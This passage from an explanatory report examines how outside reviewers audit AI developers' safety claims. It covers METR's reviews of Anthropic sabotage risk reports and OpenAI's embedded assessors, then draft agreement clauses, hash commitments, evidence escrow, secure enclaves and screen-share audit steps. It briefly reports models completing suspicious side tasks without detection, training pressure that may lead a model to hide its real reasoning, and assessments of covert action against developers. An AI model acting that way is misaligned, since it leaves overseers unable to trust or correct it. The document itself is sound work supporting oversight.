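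An outside reviewer could take over some of these steps by writing the instructions, using another company's model, and checking a sample of the model's conclusions against the original records. They could also ask the developer to remove a known incident from a test copy of the draft, then check whether the model flags the omission. For now, an AI reviewer run by the developer is best treated as a thorough internal check. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an outside audit of these reports, had not asked for one.

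### How METR reviewed Anthropic's reports

METR has been unusually open about the terms of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had argued that these models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

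The review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft that included its proposed redactions. The team also received an unredacted internal critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. Team members could discuss this material with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel, but at first they couldn't share it with other METR colleagues.

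METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of ten assumptions its analysis depended on, similar to the one it had used with OpenAI. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently lower its scores on relevant tests. Another was that Anthropic had shared everything researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's abilities could be. Anthropic answered in written representations, which METR could not publish.

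METR took two steps to make the answers more reliable. It asked Anthropic to let employees read them, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could notice. It also got permission to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact volunteers and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had done only one interview and found no substantial inconsistencies. The method is good, but one interview is too few to support much confidence.

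METR's follow-up questions achieved more. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer. Such pressure matters because a model trained to make its reasoning look good may learn to leave out its real reasons. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer may have been an honest mistake, but a review that stopped at the signed checklist would have relied on it.

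Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much *effective compute* had grown between models. This measure counts better algorithms as well as more computing. METR received some of the method but reported that it couldn't directly verify the figures.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, using four criteria that other reviewers could easily adopt:

1. How much did the developer remove, and what kind of information was it?
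2. Do the reasons the developer gave in public hold up?
3. Is there a reasonable balance between the developer's interests and the public's interest in knowing?
4. Does anything the developer removed bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

METR found the redactions small and justified. It confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that the rest of the text was untouched. The only redactions METR considered material to its assessment hid some evidence about how far Anthropic's models' capabilities had advanced. METR recommended that Anthropic summarize this evidence, and Anthropic added a description.

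METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and applied the same criteria to five redactions. METR accepted all five but disagreed with some details. It thought that a passage Anthropic had removed for "public safety" reasons should also be labeled as operational security, and that Anthropic could publish part of another passage with little downside.

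The criteria do not cover information left out of the document, a gap the March review acknowledges. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR did not assess whether those answers belonged in the public report. If Anthropic left an incident out of its draft, a review of the redactions would not reveal the omission.

METR dealt with part of this problem by marking where private information had changed its view. For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had unnoticed faults. Readers can't check the private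 information, but they can see that METR's view depends on it.

Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's first draft, and the revision led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions and, in its summary, recommended the earlier review because it covered the report as METR first received it. Compliance reviews should likewise tell readers about both the original statement and the correction when a developer corrects a false statement after the reviewer finds it.

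Anthropic checked both reviews before publication under a non-disclosure agreement. It changed nothing in the 2025 review. In the March review, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the new model. Anthropic also had a general right to veto the March review, which METR wants to replace with a right only to redact. METR was free throughout to tell people the review was taking place, which made the veto less dangerous because they would have noticed if nothing was published.

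Two months later, in May 2026, METR published a harsher review of another Anthropic report. It concluded that the company's evidence did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as negative. METR still agreed with the claim because of evidence from elsewhere. METR was therefore able to publish serious criticism of Anthropic, but because it accepted the company's main conclusion, the review was not a severe test of how much criticism Anthropic would tolerate.

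### A post that OpenAI had to approve

The terms were different when METR evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR says at the start of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it. METR had access to the model, its raw chain of thought, and OpenAI's updated answers to a questionnaire. Because METR was testing a model rather than reviewing a company document, it had no redactions to judge by the four criteria.

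METR understood informally that OpenAI would check the report only for confidential information, and METR said it made no changes to its conclusions or tone. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

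On paper, Anthropic's veto in March was at least as broad, but readers can learn more about the material it kept out, which is the more important difference. For Anthropic's reports, METR described how many passages the company had removed, what kind of information they contained and whether they mattered. For GPT-5.6 Sol, readers have METR's assurance that the approval process did no harm, but no comparable account of the private material.

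The right to block conclusions also affects how to read the favourable ones. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught several cases of misbehaviour and that OpenAI had shared them. That is reasonable, but OpenAI selected the incidents and could have stopped METR from publishing a less flattering conclusion about them. There is no sign that OpenAI would have done so, but readers have no way to check.

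### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon backed "editorial independence". Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's position with some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October.

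Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides built a working relationship. OpenAI replied that it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

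The companies have a reasonable case for some control. An embedded evaluator may see plans that are very valuable to a competitor, and an evaluator who publishes a secret by mistake can't take it back. In an open letter now signed by more than 200 researchers, the evaluators ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Independent control needn't include the right to publish trade secrets. The main disagreement is about who decides whether a sentence reveals a secret or is merely embarrassing to the company.

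Anthropic's rule for new firms is hard to defend, because a company can protect its secrets by redacting them and doesn't need to approve the rest of the report. New evaluators are also the least able to object, because they have no reputation to fall back on if the relationship ends. If Anthropic can't yet judge how a new firm handles sensitive material, that would justify showing the firm less at first or allowing more time for redactions, but not a right to approve the firm's conclusions.

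Better contracts wouldn't remove all the pressure. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, acknowledged that fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders affected how they wrote and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack.

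### The terms OpenAI announced in November

By mid-November OpenAI had signed agreements with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for scope, disputes, employee discussions, conflicts of interest and publication. The passages that Mowshowitz quotes from it and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show that the assessors' tasks and access differ considerably.

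| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Saved versions of the model, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
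| Transluce | Assess OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | OpenAI's internal models and systems |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most complete terms for such a review. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, working on devices that OpenAI provides. OpenAI pays for the computing but does not pay Transluce. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant any further access that Transluce requests. Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

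Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, though Transluce can tell readers if these meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. The second restriction is more serious, because if Transluce found that OpenAI's tests failed on an internal model, it couldn't tell the public, even in a report that revealed no trade secrets. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings and can hear disputes over access and redactions.

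Apollo will publish two reports and list in each the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

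METR can set its own priorities within the agreed training run and access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. The main audience for Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Outsiders should give Goodfire's work less weight than METR's as a check on OpenAI's claims.

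Critics argued that none of this amounts to the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

The critics are right about access, but the publication terms for Transluce and Apollo are clearly better than those in the 2025 contract excerpts, which required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval to publish. The two assessors have also been able to disclose their main terms publicly.

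### Clauses to settle before the first call

Agreements for a remote review can be much shorter than these. For the hacking test, a reviewer could propose the following wording, with time limits adjusted to the case.

| Clause | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | The developer will show all records of the hacking test for this model, including repeated and unfinished runs, and will explain how it searched for them. |
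| Notes | The reviewer may write down file names, times, scores and its own reasoning. The developer may ask it to remove hazardous details, but may not otherwise edit the notes. |
| Retention | The reviewer may keep its notes for five years. The developer will preserve the original records for the same period and show them again on request. |
| Redaction disclosure | The published report will mark each redaction, give the reason for it, and state whether it affects a conclusion. The developer may not redact a finding because it is unfavourable. |
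| Disputes | If the two sides disagree about a redaction, a person they chose jointly in advance will decide within ten working days. |
| Refusals | The reviewer may publish what it asked to see, what the developer refused, and which statements it could not check as a result. |

The retention clause matters most when the reviewer can't keep copies. Under the clause, failing to keep a record would break a written promise, although the reviewer still wouldn't have custody of the records.

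The person who settles disputes should come from outside the developer. Transluce's route, which takes disputes to a board committee, is better than leaving the decision to the managers under review, but that committee is still part of the foundation's board. An outside lawyer with some technical help could read the disputed sentence in confidence and decide whether it reveals a secret.

The agreement also needs a publication date, because without one a developer could block a finding by repeatedly delaying its publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but little sense for a finding that the company finished its hacking test four days after release, because the company can no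 longer change that date.

If the developer resists most of these clauses, the reviewer should insist on the one about refusals. It doesn't require the developer to reveal any secrets, and it lets the reviewer disclose a gap in the review as a scope limitation, so readers can take it into account. For example, a report could state that the developer declined to list all the runs of the hacking test, so the reviewer could not determine whether 17 was the only score.

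## Fixing the record before it is shown

A retention clause requires the developer to keep the log of the hacking test and show it again on request. But when the developer shows the log on screen a year later, the reviewer also needs a way to tell that it's the same log.

A reviewer who kept no evidence cannot recheck a result without the developer's help. Suppose the reviewer saw a log in which a model scored 17, and a reader objects that the scoring rule counted two nearly finished tasks as failures, so the score should have been 19. The reviewer has to ask for another call and wait for the developer to agree. If the reviewer has changed jobs by then, nobody left at the reviewing organisation has seen the log. If the log now shows 15 or 19, the only evidence that it once showed 17 is the reviewer's memory.

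An honest developer has a problem here too, because it can't disprove an accusation that it changed the log between the two calls. Both sides therefore have a reason to fix the record before the first call, so that later changes are detectable. Most tools for doing this don't require the reviewer to receive the record.

### Chain of custody

Police forces have long had this problem with physical evidence. They handle it with a *chain of custody*, a record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. An officer who picks up a phone at a crime scene gives it a number, writes down the time and place, and seals it in a bag. Everyone who receives the bag signs for it. An examiner who breaks the seal notes the time, copies the phone's contents, works on the copy and reseals the phone. Years later, anyone can check the signatures for a gap. A gap means that nobody can rule out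 tampering during that period, though it doesn't prove that any took place. Courts have their own rules about how much a gap matters.

The log of the hacking test also has a chain, which runs from the machine that carried out the test to the reviewer's screen.

| Step | What a full record would contain | What the reviewer learns from a screen share |
|---|---|---|
| The test machine writes the log | The machine, the software version, the start and finish times | Whatever times the log displays |
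| The log moves to a storage system | Who or what moved it, and whether the copy matched the original | Nothing, unless the reviewer asks |
| The log stays in storage for months | Every account that opened it or could edit it | Nothing, unless the employee opens the access history |
| An employee retrieves it | Which file, from which folder, through which account | Only the steps that the employee carries out during the call |
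| The reviewer examines it | The file itself, or a fingerprint of it | A picture of some of its contents |
| The call ends | Who now holds what | The reviewer holds notes at most |

The developer may have excellent custody records for the period before the call, but the reviewer hasn't seen them. Asking for the access history would help, although the developer keeps that record too. The gap at the call itself is more serious. The reviewer receives only a picture of the file, so the chain of custody ends at the employee's laptop, and better questions can't fix that. The reviewer needs to take away something tied to the file, such as a hash, which is so small and reveals so little that developers have few grounds for refusing it.

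### Hash commitments

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a *hash*. The same input always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the input gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters. Its hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and its hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3, which anyone can confirm with free software.

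The only way to recover a file from a good hash is to guess files and try them. It's also practically impossible to find two different files with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes, but SHA-256 has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible outputs and nobody has found a pair. Researchers have produced pairs for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so the agreement should name the function.

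To make a *hash commitment*, the developer computes the hash of the log and gives it to the reviewer in advance. When the developer later produces the log, the reviewer hashes it and compares the two hashes. Changing even one digit, such as turning a 17 into a 19, would produce a different hash, so if all 64 characters match, the log is the one the developer committed to.

Screen sharing complicates the comparison, because a reviewer who sees only a picture of a file can't hash the file. An employee could run the hash function during the call, but the developer controls that computer and, if dishonest, could rig the program to print the expected string. If the agreement allows it, the reviewer can retype a record of a few lines exactly, hash it on their own computer and then delete the copy. For a long log, someone both sides trust, such as the outside lawyer who settles disputes over redactions,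 could receive the file briefly and hash it.

### One fingerprint for 10,000 records

Suppose the developer ran its 50-task hacking test 200 times last year, on various models, and stored each attempt at a task as a separate record, for a total of 10,000 records. The reviewer wants to check a random selection, and the developer doesn't want to release the rest. If the developer had hashed all the records as a single file, the reviewer would need the whole file to check any one record.

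A *hash tree*, or Merkle tree after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. The developer builds it as follows:

1. Hash each record, which gives 10,000 hashes.
2. Join neighbouring hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which gives 5,000.
3. Keep going. The number of hashes falls to 2,500, 1,250, 625, 313, 157, 79, 40, 20, 10, 5, 3, 2 and finally 1. Where the number is odd, the leftover hash moves up without a partner.
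4. Give the reviewer the last hash, called the *root*, and the number of records.

The reviewer then picks a record at random, say number 6,214. The developer shows that record and the hash of its neighbour. The reviewer hashes the record, joins the result to the neighbour's hash and hashes the pair, which gives one of the 5,000 hashes on the next level. The developer supplies the neighbour of that hash, and they repeat the process up the tree. After at most 14 rounds, the reviewer has a single hash, which should equal the root.

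The number is 14 because each added level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Thirteen levels can hold 8,192 records, which is too few, and fourteen can hold 16,384. For *n* records, the number of further hashes is log<sub>2</sub> *n*, rounded up, so a million records would need only 20.

The developer can't invent neighbouring hashes to make a false record fit. They would have to combine into the root the reviewer already has, which is as hard as finding two files with the same hash.

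At this scale, the space the tree saves matters little. The 14 hashes for one record take up 448 bytes, but a list of all 10,000 hashes would take up only about 320 kilobytes, which is easy to email. The root is more useful for a remote review because it fits on one line of the reviewer's notes. A reviewer who may take notes but no copies can leave the call with a commitment to every record in the tree.

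The reviewer must have the root before choosing any records, because a developer that knew the choices in advance could alter just those records and then build the tree. The reviewer should also choose the records with a random-number program whose output the developer can't predict. The number of records to pick depends on how rare a problem the reviewer wants to catch.

### Secret values and trusted dates

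Short records need extra protection. A record reading "Task 23: failed" has only one likely alternative, "Task 23: solved", so anyone with its hash could hash both versions and see which one matched. A total score out of 50 has 51 possibilities, which a laptop could try in far less than a second. The hash tree makes this worse because checking one record reveals the hash of its neighbour, a record the developer may not have wanted to show.

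The developer can prevent such guessing by adding a long random value to each record before hashing it, and keeping that value secret until it shows the record. Every record needs its own value, or showing one record would expose the others to guessing. If the developer loses a value, nobody can check that record against its hash, so the duty to retain records should also cover these values.

A hash by itself carries no date, so a developer could compute one in June and claim to have computed it in March. To prevent this, the developer can get a trusted timestamp by sending the hash to an independent service, which adds the time and digitally signs the two together. The service never sees the file. A simpler method is to email the hash to the reviewer, whose mail server records when it arrived.

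A timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain moment, but not when it was created. If someone invents a log on 10 March and has it stamped on 11 March, the stamp is still valid. Early stamping is valuable because it makes later changes detectable. A stamp from March would expose the two boxes that an employee ticked on the release checklist in April, but a stamp from June would cover only the altered version. Developers would do best to stamp their records automatically every night, before anyone knows which ones a reviewer will ask about.

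To show that a record is no older than a certain date, the reviewer can send the developer an unpredictable number shortly before a test, which the developer then uses to set the order of the 50 tasks. A log with the tasks in that order can't come from an earlier run, unless someone has rearranged it. This only works for tests that haven't happened yet.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A developer can hash an invented log just as it can a real one. If its staff made up the score of 17 before they built the tree, every check will still succeed, because the commitment only protects the record from later changes and doesn't show that it was true to begin with.

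The root also doesn't reveal missing records. In the earlier example, the company ran the test four times on the same model, with scores of 22, 17, 24 and 21. If it leaves out every run except the one it reported, it can build a tree with 9,850 records instead of 10,000, and nothing in the root will show the gap. The reviewer still needs a count of jobs or a cloud bill from outside the selection to find it. Nightly commitments make such omissions riskier, though, because the developer has to drop the run that scored 22 on the same day, before it knows whether a later run will score lower.

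A developer could also make several commitments and reveal only the convenient one. For example, it could write two versions of its framework, with thresholds of 15 and 20, have both timestamped in January, and in March show whichever suits the result. To prevent this, the developer should number its commitments, include the previous commitment's hash in each new one, and send each to the reviewer as it is made. A second version of the framework would then either appear in the series as another commitment or be missing from it.

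A reviewer can't recover a file from its hash. If the developer deletes the log, the reviewer has only a 64-character hash and no file to check against it. That might support an accusation that the developer broke its promise to keep the log, but it doesn't show what the score was. A commitment is therefore useful only if the developer also has a duty to preserve the file.

### How the newspapers lost their search results

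Files can be lost by accident. In 2024 The New York Times, the Daily News and other newspapers were suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using their articles to train AI models. In a joint letter with OpenAI to the court, the Times and Daily News plaintiffs said that identifying which of their works were in the training data was "foundational" to the cases.

OpenAI let the newspapers' lawyers and experts search the training data on two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that it provided. Austin (2024) reports that they had spent more than 150 hours searching since 1 November. On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased all the programs and search results that the newspapers had stored on one of the machines, according to the newspapers' letter, quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*.

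OpenAI recovered most of the data, but without the folder structure and file names. The newspapers told the court that they therefore couldn't tell from the recovered files where OpenAI had used their articles, and had to start again. Karpan (2024), in *NYT To OpenAI*, puts the loss at a week's worth of search results, while eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* refers to weeks of work.

The newspapers said they had no reason to believe that the erasure was intentional. In a response that Mealey's lists among the court filings, OpenAI's lawyers denied that the company had deleted evidence. They wrote that the newspapers had asked for a change to the machine's configuration, and that the change removed the folder structure and some file names from a drive meant for temporary storage. They also wrote that there was no reason to think any files were lost.

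On either account, the missing material was the newspapers' own work and not OpenAI's training data. A copy of the search results on the lawyers' own computers would have helped, but a hash of the training data wouldn't have. An agreement for this kind of inspection should therefore let reviewers take their working notes away each evening, or at least back them up on a system that the developer's engineers can't reach. A commitment should also cover each file's name and folder along with its contents, because most of the contents survived here and the newspapers still couldn't use them.

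The two sides have since fought over what OpenAI can search. In July 2026, The New York Times (2026) reported that the publishers had asked the court for monetary penalties and other sanctions. They alleged that OpenAI had for two years misrepresented its ability to search its training data and output logs for Daily News content. The allegation comes from opposing lawyers and relies on a deposition largely redacted in the public documents, so outsiders can't judge it. But anyone who inspects records on a developer's systems depends on the developer to explain which searches are possible, and a false or mistaken explanation can hide more than a missing file would.

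### Ways to preserve the file

The same lawsuit led to a strict retention duty. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, ordered OpenAI on 13 May to preserve all the output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or privacy law might require it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the ongoing duty that October, with some exceptions. The preserved logs could help the newspapers' case only if the newspapers could see them. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang told OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text.

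A reviewer should ask for a duty to keep only specific records, such as those of one hacking test. This barely affects privacy, whereas a duty that covers all customers' conversations would greatly reduce it. The parties then have to decide who will hold the records.

| Arrangement | What protects the file | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed copy held by the developer | A seal or hash reveals changes, and a written promise forbids disposal | The developer can still lose or destroy it |
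| Evidence store run by the developer | The reviewer can log in, and the store follows security rules agreed in advance | The developer runs the machines and can cut off access |
| Independent escrow | An outside firm holds a copy and releases it on agreed conditions | It costs money and creates another place from which the file can leak |
| Regulator access on demand | The law punishes refusal or destruction | Private reviewers have no such power |

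Escrow gives the best protection against destruction, and keeping the file and its key apart reduces the risk of a leak. The developer encrypts the log, deposits it with a law firm and gives the key to somebody else, such as the person who settles disputes. Neither the firm nor the key holder can read the log alone, and the developer can't destroy the deposited copy. Somebody should open the deposit once at the start and check its hash, because an encrypted file of nonsense looks the same as an encrypted log.

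North American electricity regulators have tried most of the other arrangements with the same evidence. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces grid reliability rules, and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees it. One rule, CIP-014, requires transmission companies to identify the substations whose loss in a physical attack could cause cascading blackouts, and to plan how to protect them. Records of these substations and plans would be very useful to an attacker, so the rule originally required companies to keep all their compliance evidence at their own sites.

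Texas RE's *CIP-014 Evidence Review and Data Handling Process* describes how one of NERC's regional bodies worked under that rule. Its auditors read the evidence on site. Before they left, they and the company's staff secured it together, for example on an encrypted disc or in a tamper-resistant envelope. The company had to keep it for at least three years, produce it on reasonable notice, and get Texas RE's written consent before disposing of it. The auditors took away only brief notes and a list of file names. A remote reviewer allowed to take notes would be in much the same position, except that nobody from the reviewer's side would be there to see the evidence sealed. Recording a hash of each file next to its name would largely make up for that.

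This arrangement stopped working when auditors couldn't travel. According to FERC's *Order Approving Modifications to the Compliance Section of Reliability Standard CIP-014* (2022), NERC said that some companies refused site visits during the pandemic, and some also refused to show the evidence over a secure video link. NERC could not monitor their compliance until they chose to let auditors back in.

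NERC asked to drop the rule and use its Secure Evidence Locker instead. Companies upload their evidence to this online store, which encrypts it immediately and keeps each company's files separate. NERC makes no backups and removes the files when the audit ends. The Edison Electric Institute, a trade association of power companies, objected that a hostile state could break into a store holding many companies' secrets, and that companies couldn't verify whether NERC had deleted their files. The institute suggested secure videoconferencing as an "equally effective" alternative.

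FERC sided with NERC, finding that limiting auditors to reading evidence on site, when a secure alternative exists, makes it harder for them to examine the evidence in depth. The claim about videoconferencing came from an association whose members would rather not upload files, and FERC didn't directly test it, so the case provides little evidence about how well auditors do over video. It provides better evidence about the paperwork burden, since FERC expected each company's paperwork to stay at about 33 hours a year whether the company kept the evidence on site or uploaded it.

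FERC's order also describes letting a company build its own locker instead of using NERC's, which is the closest precedent for an AI developer. NPCC (2023), the regional body for the north-eastern grid, let companies show CIP-014 evidence on a system where auditors could view the files directly, give auditors remote desktop access, or upload the evidence to a locker. Remote desktop access is better than an ordinary screen share because the auditor, not an employee, decides which file to open.

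AI developers could copy this quite easily. A developer would load the test records into a store with security rules that both sides have agreed, commit to the records' hashes, and give the reviewer a login for as long as the retention duty lasts. However, power companies have a legal duty to provide evidence, and a reviewer with only a contract would have less recourse if the login stopped working. NERC's own locker is also emptied after each audit, so it isn't an archive. A reviewer using a similar store would still need the hashes and a promise that the originals would be kept.

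### Secure enclaves

While hashes and lockers handle existing records, a *secure enclave* (also called a trusted execution environment) can produce a new one that neither side can fake. It's an isolated part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so even the machine's owner can't read or change what happens inside. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for running safety tests in one.

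When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the loaded software and signs the hash with a key that nobody can extract, producing an *attestation*. The developer and the reviewer each check the attestation against the software they agreed on. The developer then sends its model to the enclave and the reviewer sends the test, both encrypted, so the developer never sees the questions and the reviewer never sees the model. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result. A second attestation, recorded in a public log, ties that result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.

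This would confirm that the hacking test ran and which version of the model it ran on, both of which are hard to check over a screen share. For customers, an enclave that serves the model can also check that the model's hash matches the tested version's, and attest to this with every answer. That would show that the company released the version it tested, but not whether the hacking tasks were hard enough or whether the model held back during the test.

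Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclave hardware and used it to run Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. They compressed the model to fit into memory. The table compares this setup with the same compressed model on a similar processor without an enclave, and with a less compressed version on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs these models.

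| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU, but by the prices in the table, that figure compares the ordinary processor with the GPU.

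These costs are tolerable for a small test. If the 50 hacking tasks needed a million tokens in total, the enclave would cost $58 instead of $1.20. Time is a bigger problem, because the run would take more than six days instead of about 80 minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version using GPUs with enclave features could reduce the overhead to about fivefold.

The lower accuracy is more worrying than the price. The ordinary processor scored about the same as the enclave when running the same compressed model, so the loss came mainly from compression and other differences in setup, not the enclave. The design can certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two perform equally well. A gap like the one in the table could matter a great deal for a model that scored 17 against a threshold of 20.

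Both sides also have to trust the company that makes the hardware, which was Amazon in this case. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on hardware from several vendors, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. But a flaw in any one vendor's hardware could then leak the model or the questions.

None of this yet covers training a frontier model, which takes many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. The prototype ran a small, finished model on four processor cores. Schnabl and colleagues note that the enclave features of Nvidia's H100 GPU would allow larger models, but didn't work across several GPUs. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms for checking AI companies and placed cryptographic proof of training among the least mature. An enclave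 also attests only to the work done inside it, so a developer could train another model on other machines without affecting the attestation.

Reviewing documents takes far less computing than running a large model, so enclaves may be useful for it sooner. The two sides could agree on a short program that reads the developer's test logs inside an enclave and releases only the number of runs and their scores. Without seeing any attack code, the reviewer would learn that the model scored 22, 17, 24 and 21, but only if the developer had loaded all four logs.

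## Examining documents and records over a shared screen

Until enclaves are ready for this kind of work, a reviewer who can't have copies will mostly look at records on a video call. The call about the release checklist was close to the weakest version of this, because an employee picked one document, opened it and scrolled. A reviewer who plans and directs the session can learn much more from the same kind of call.

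Suppose the developer claims that its head of safety approved every change to its public models last year before customers received it. For each change, staff open a *ticket*, an entry in the software that tracks the company's work. The head of safety signs off in a separate approval system. When the change goes live, the deployment system automatically records it. The ticket system lists 1,000 changes, and the reviewer could check them in eight steps.

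| Step | What it can expose | What can survive it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm who is on the call and which system is open | A stand-in for the head of safety; a test system opened by mistake | A prepared copy of the real system |
| 2. Direct the navigation | A rehearsed route around awkward records | Limits on what the employee's account can see |
| 3. Start from the full index | A filtered view; gaps in the numbering | A second set of records kept elsewhere |
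| 4. Choose items during the call | Examples that staff tidied for the occasion | Tidying of the whole set |
| 5. Open version histories and access logs | Late edits and backdated entries | Changes by an administrator who can rewrite the history |
| 6. Follow one decision through the ticket, approval and deployment record | Approval of the wrong version, or after release | Forgery coordinated across all three systems |
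| 7. Interview the people named | Approval without reading, or by someone else using the account | Coached answers |
| 8. Read back the notes | The reviewer's own mistakes | Anything the developer didn't show |

### Opening the right system

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Remote Assessment Guidelines and Procedures* (2021) give detailed instructions for sessions like this to assessors who check whether companies protect payment card data. Under these guidelines, the assessor starts watching before the employee opens the system, to be sure which system it is and how the employee reached it. Our reviewer would watch the employee log in, then write down the web address, the account name and the account's permissions. Everyone on the call should give their name and role, which the reviewer can compare with a staff list.

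A determined developer could still build a duplicate of its ticket system, with altered records and the same login page, that would look identical on a shared screen. The reviewer can make this harder by causing an event that only the live system should receive. For example, the reviewer could submit a bug report containing an odd phrase through the developer's public website, then ask the employee to find it. If the report appears within minutes, the system on the screen is at least connected to the real one. But a duplicate could receive new reports too, and the test doesn't show whether older tickets have been altered.

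### Finding the full list

An employee controls the keyboard, so the reviewer should give exact instructions, such as "sort by creation date, oldest first", and note any that the employee declines. Some refusals are innocent because the employee's account lacks permission. A bigger problem is that the list may leave out tickets the account can't see, with no sign that they exist. An administrator should therefore join the call briefly and display the total number of tickets, including restricted ones.

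Ticket systems often open on a filtered view, such as one team's tickets from the past month. The reviewer should ask the employee to clear every filter and include archived and deleted tickets. If the company numbers its tickets consecutively and the list jumps from 411 to 415, the reviewer should ask about the missing three. They may be abandoned drafts, but the company should be able to show that.

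Even a complete index of tickets omits changes that never had one. An engineer might have deployed an urgent fix after a chat message, or the developer might track awkward releases somewhere else. The reviewer should therefore start from the deployment system's list of changes and look for a ticket for each one. If the deployment system lists 1,043 changes and the ticket system lists 1,000, the developer has at least 43 changes to explain.

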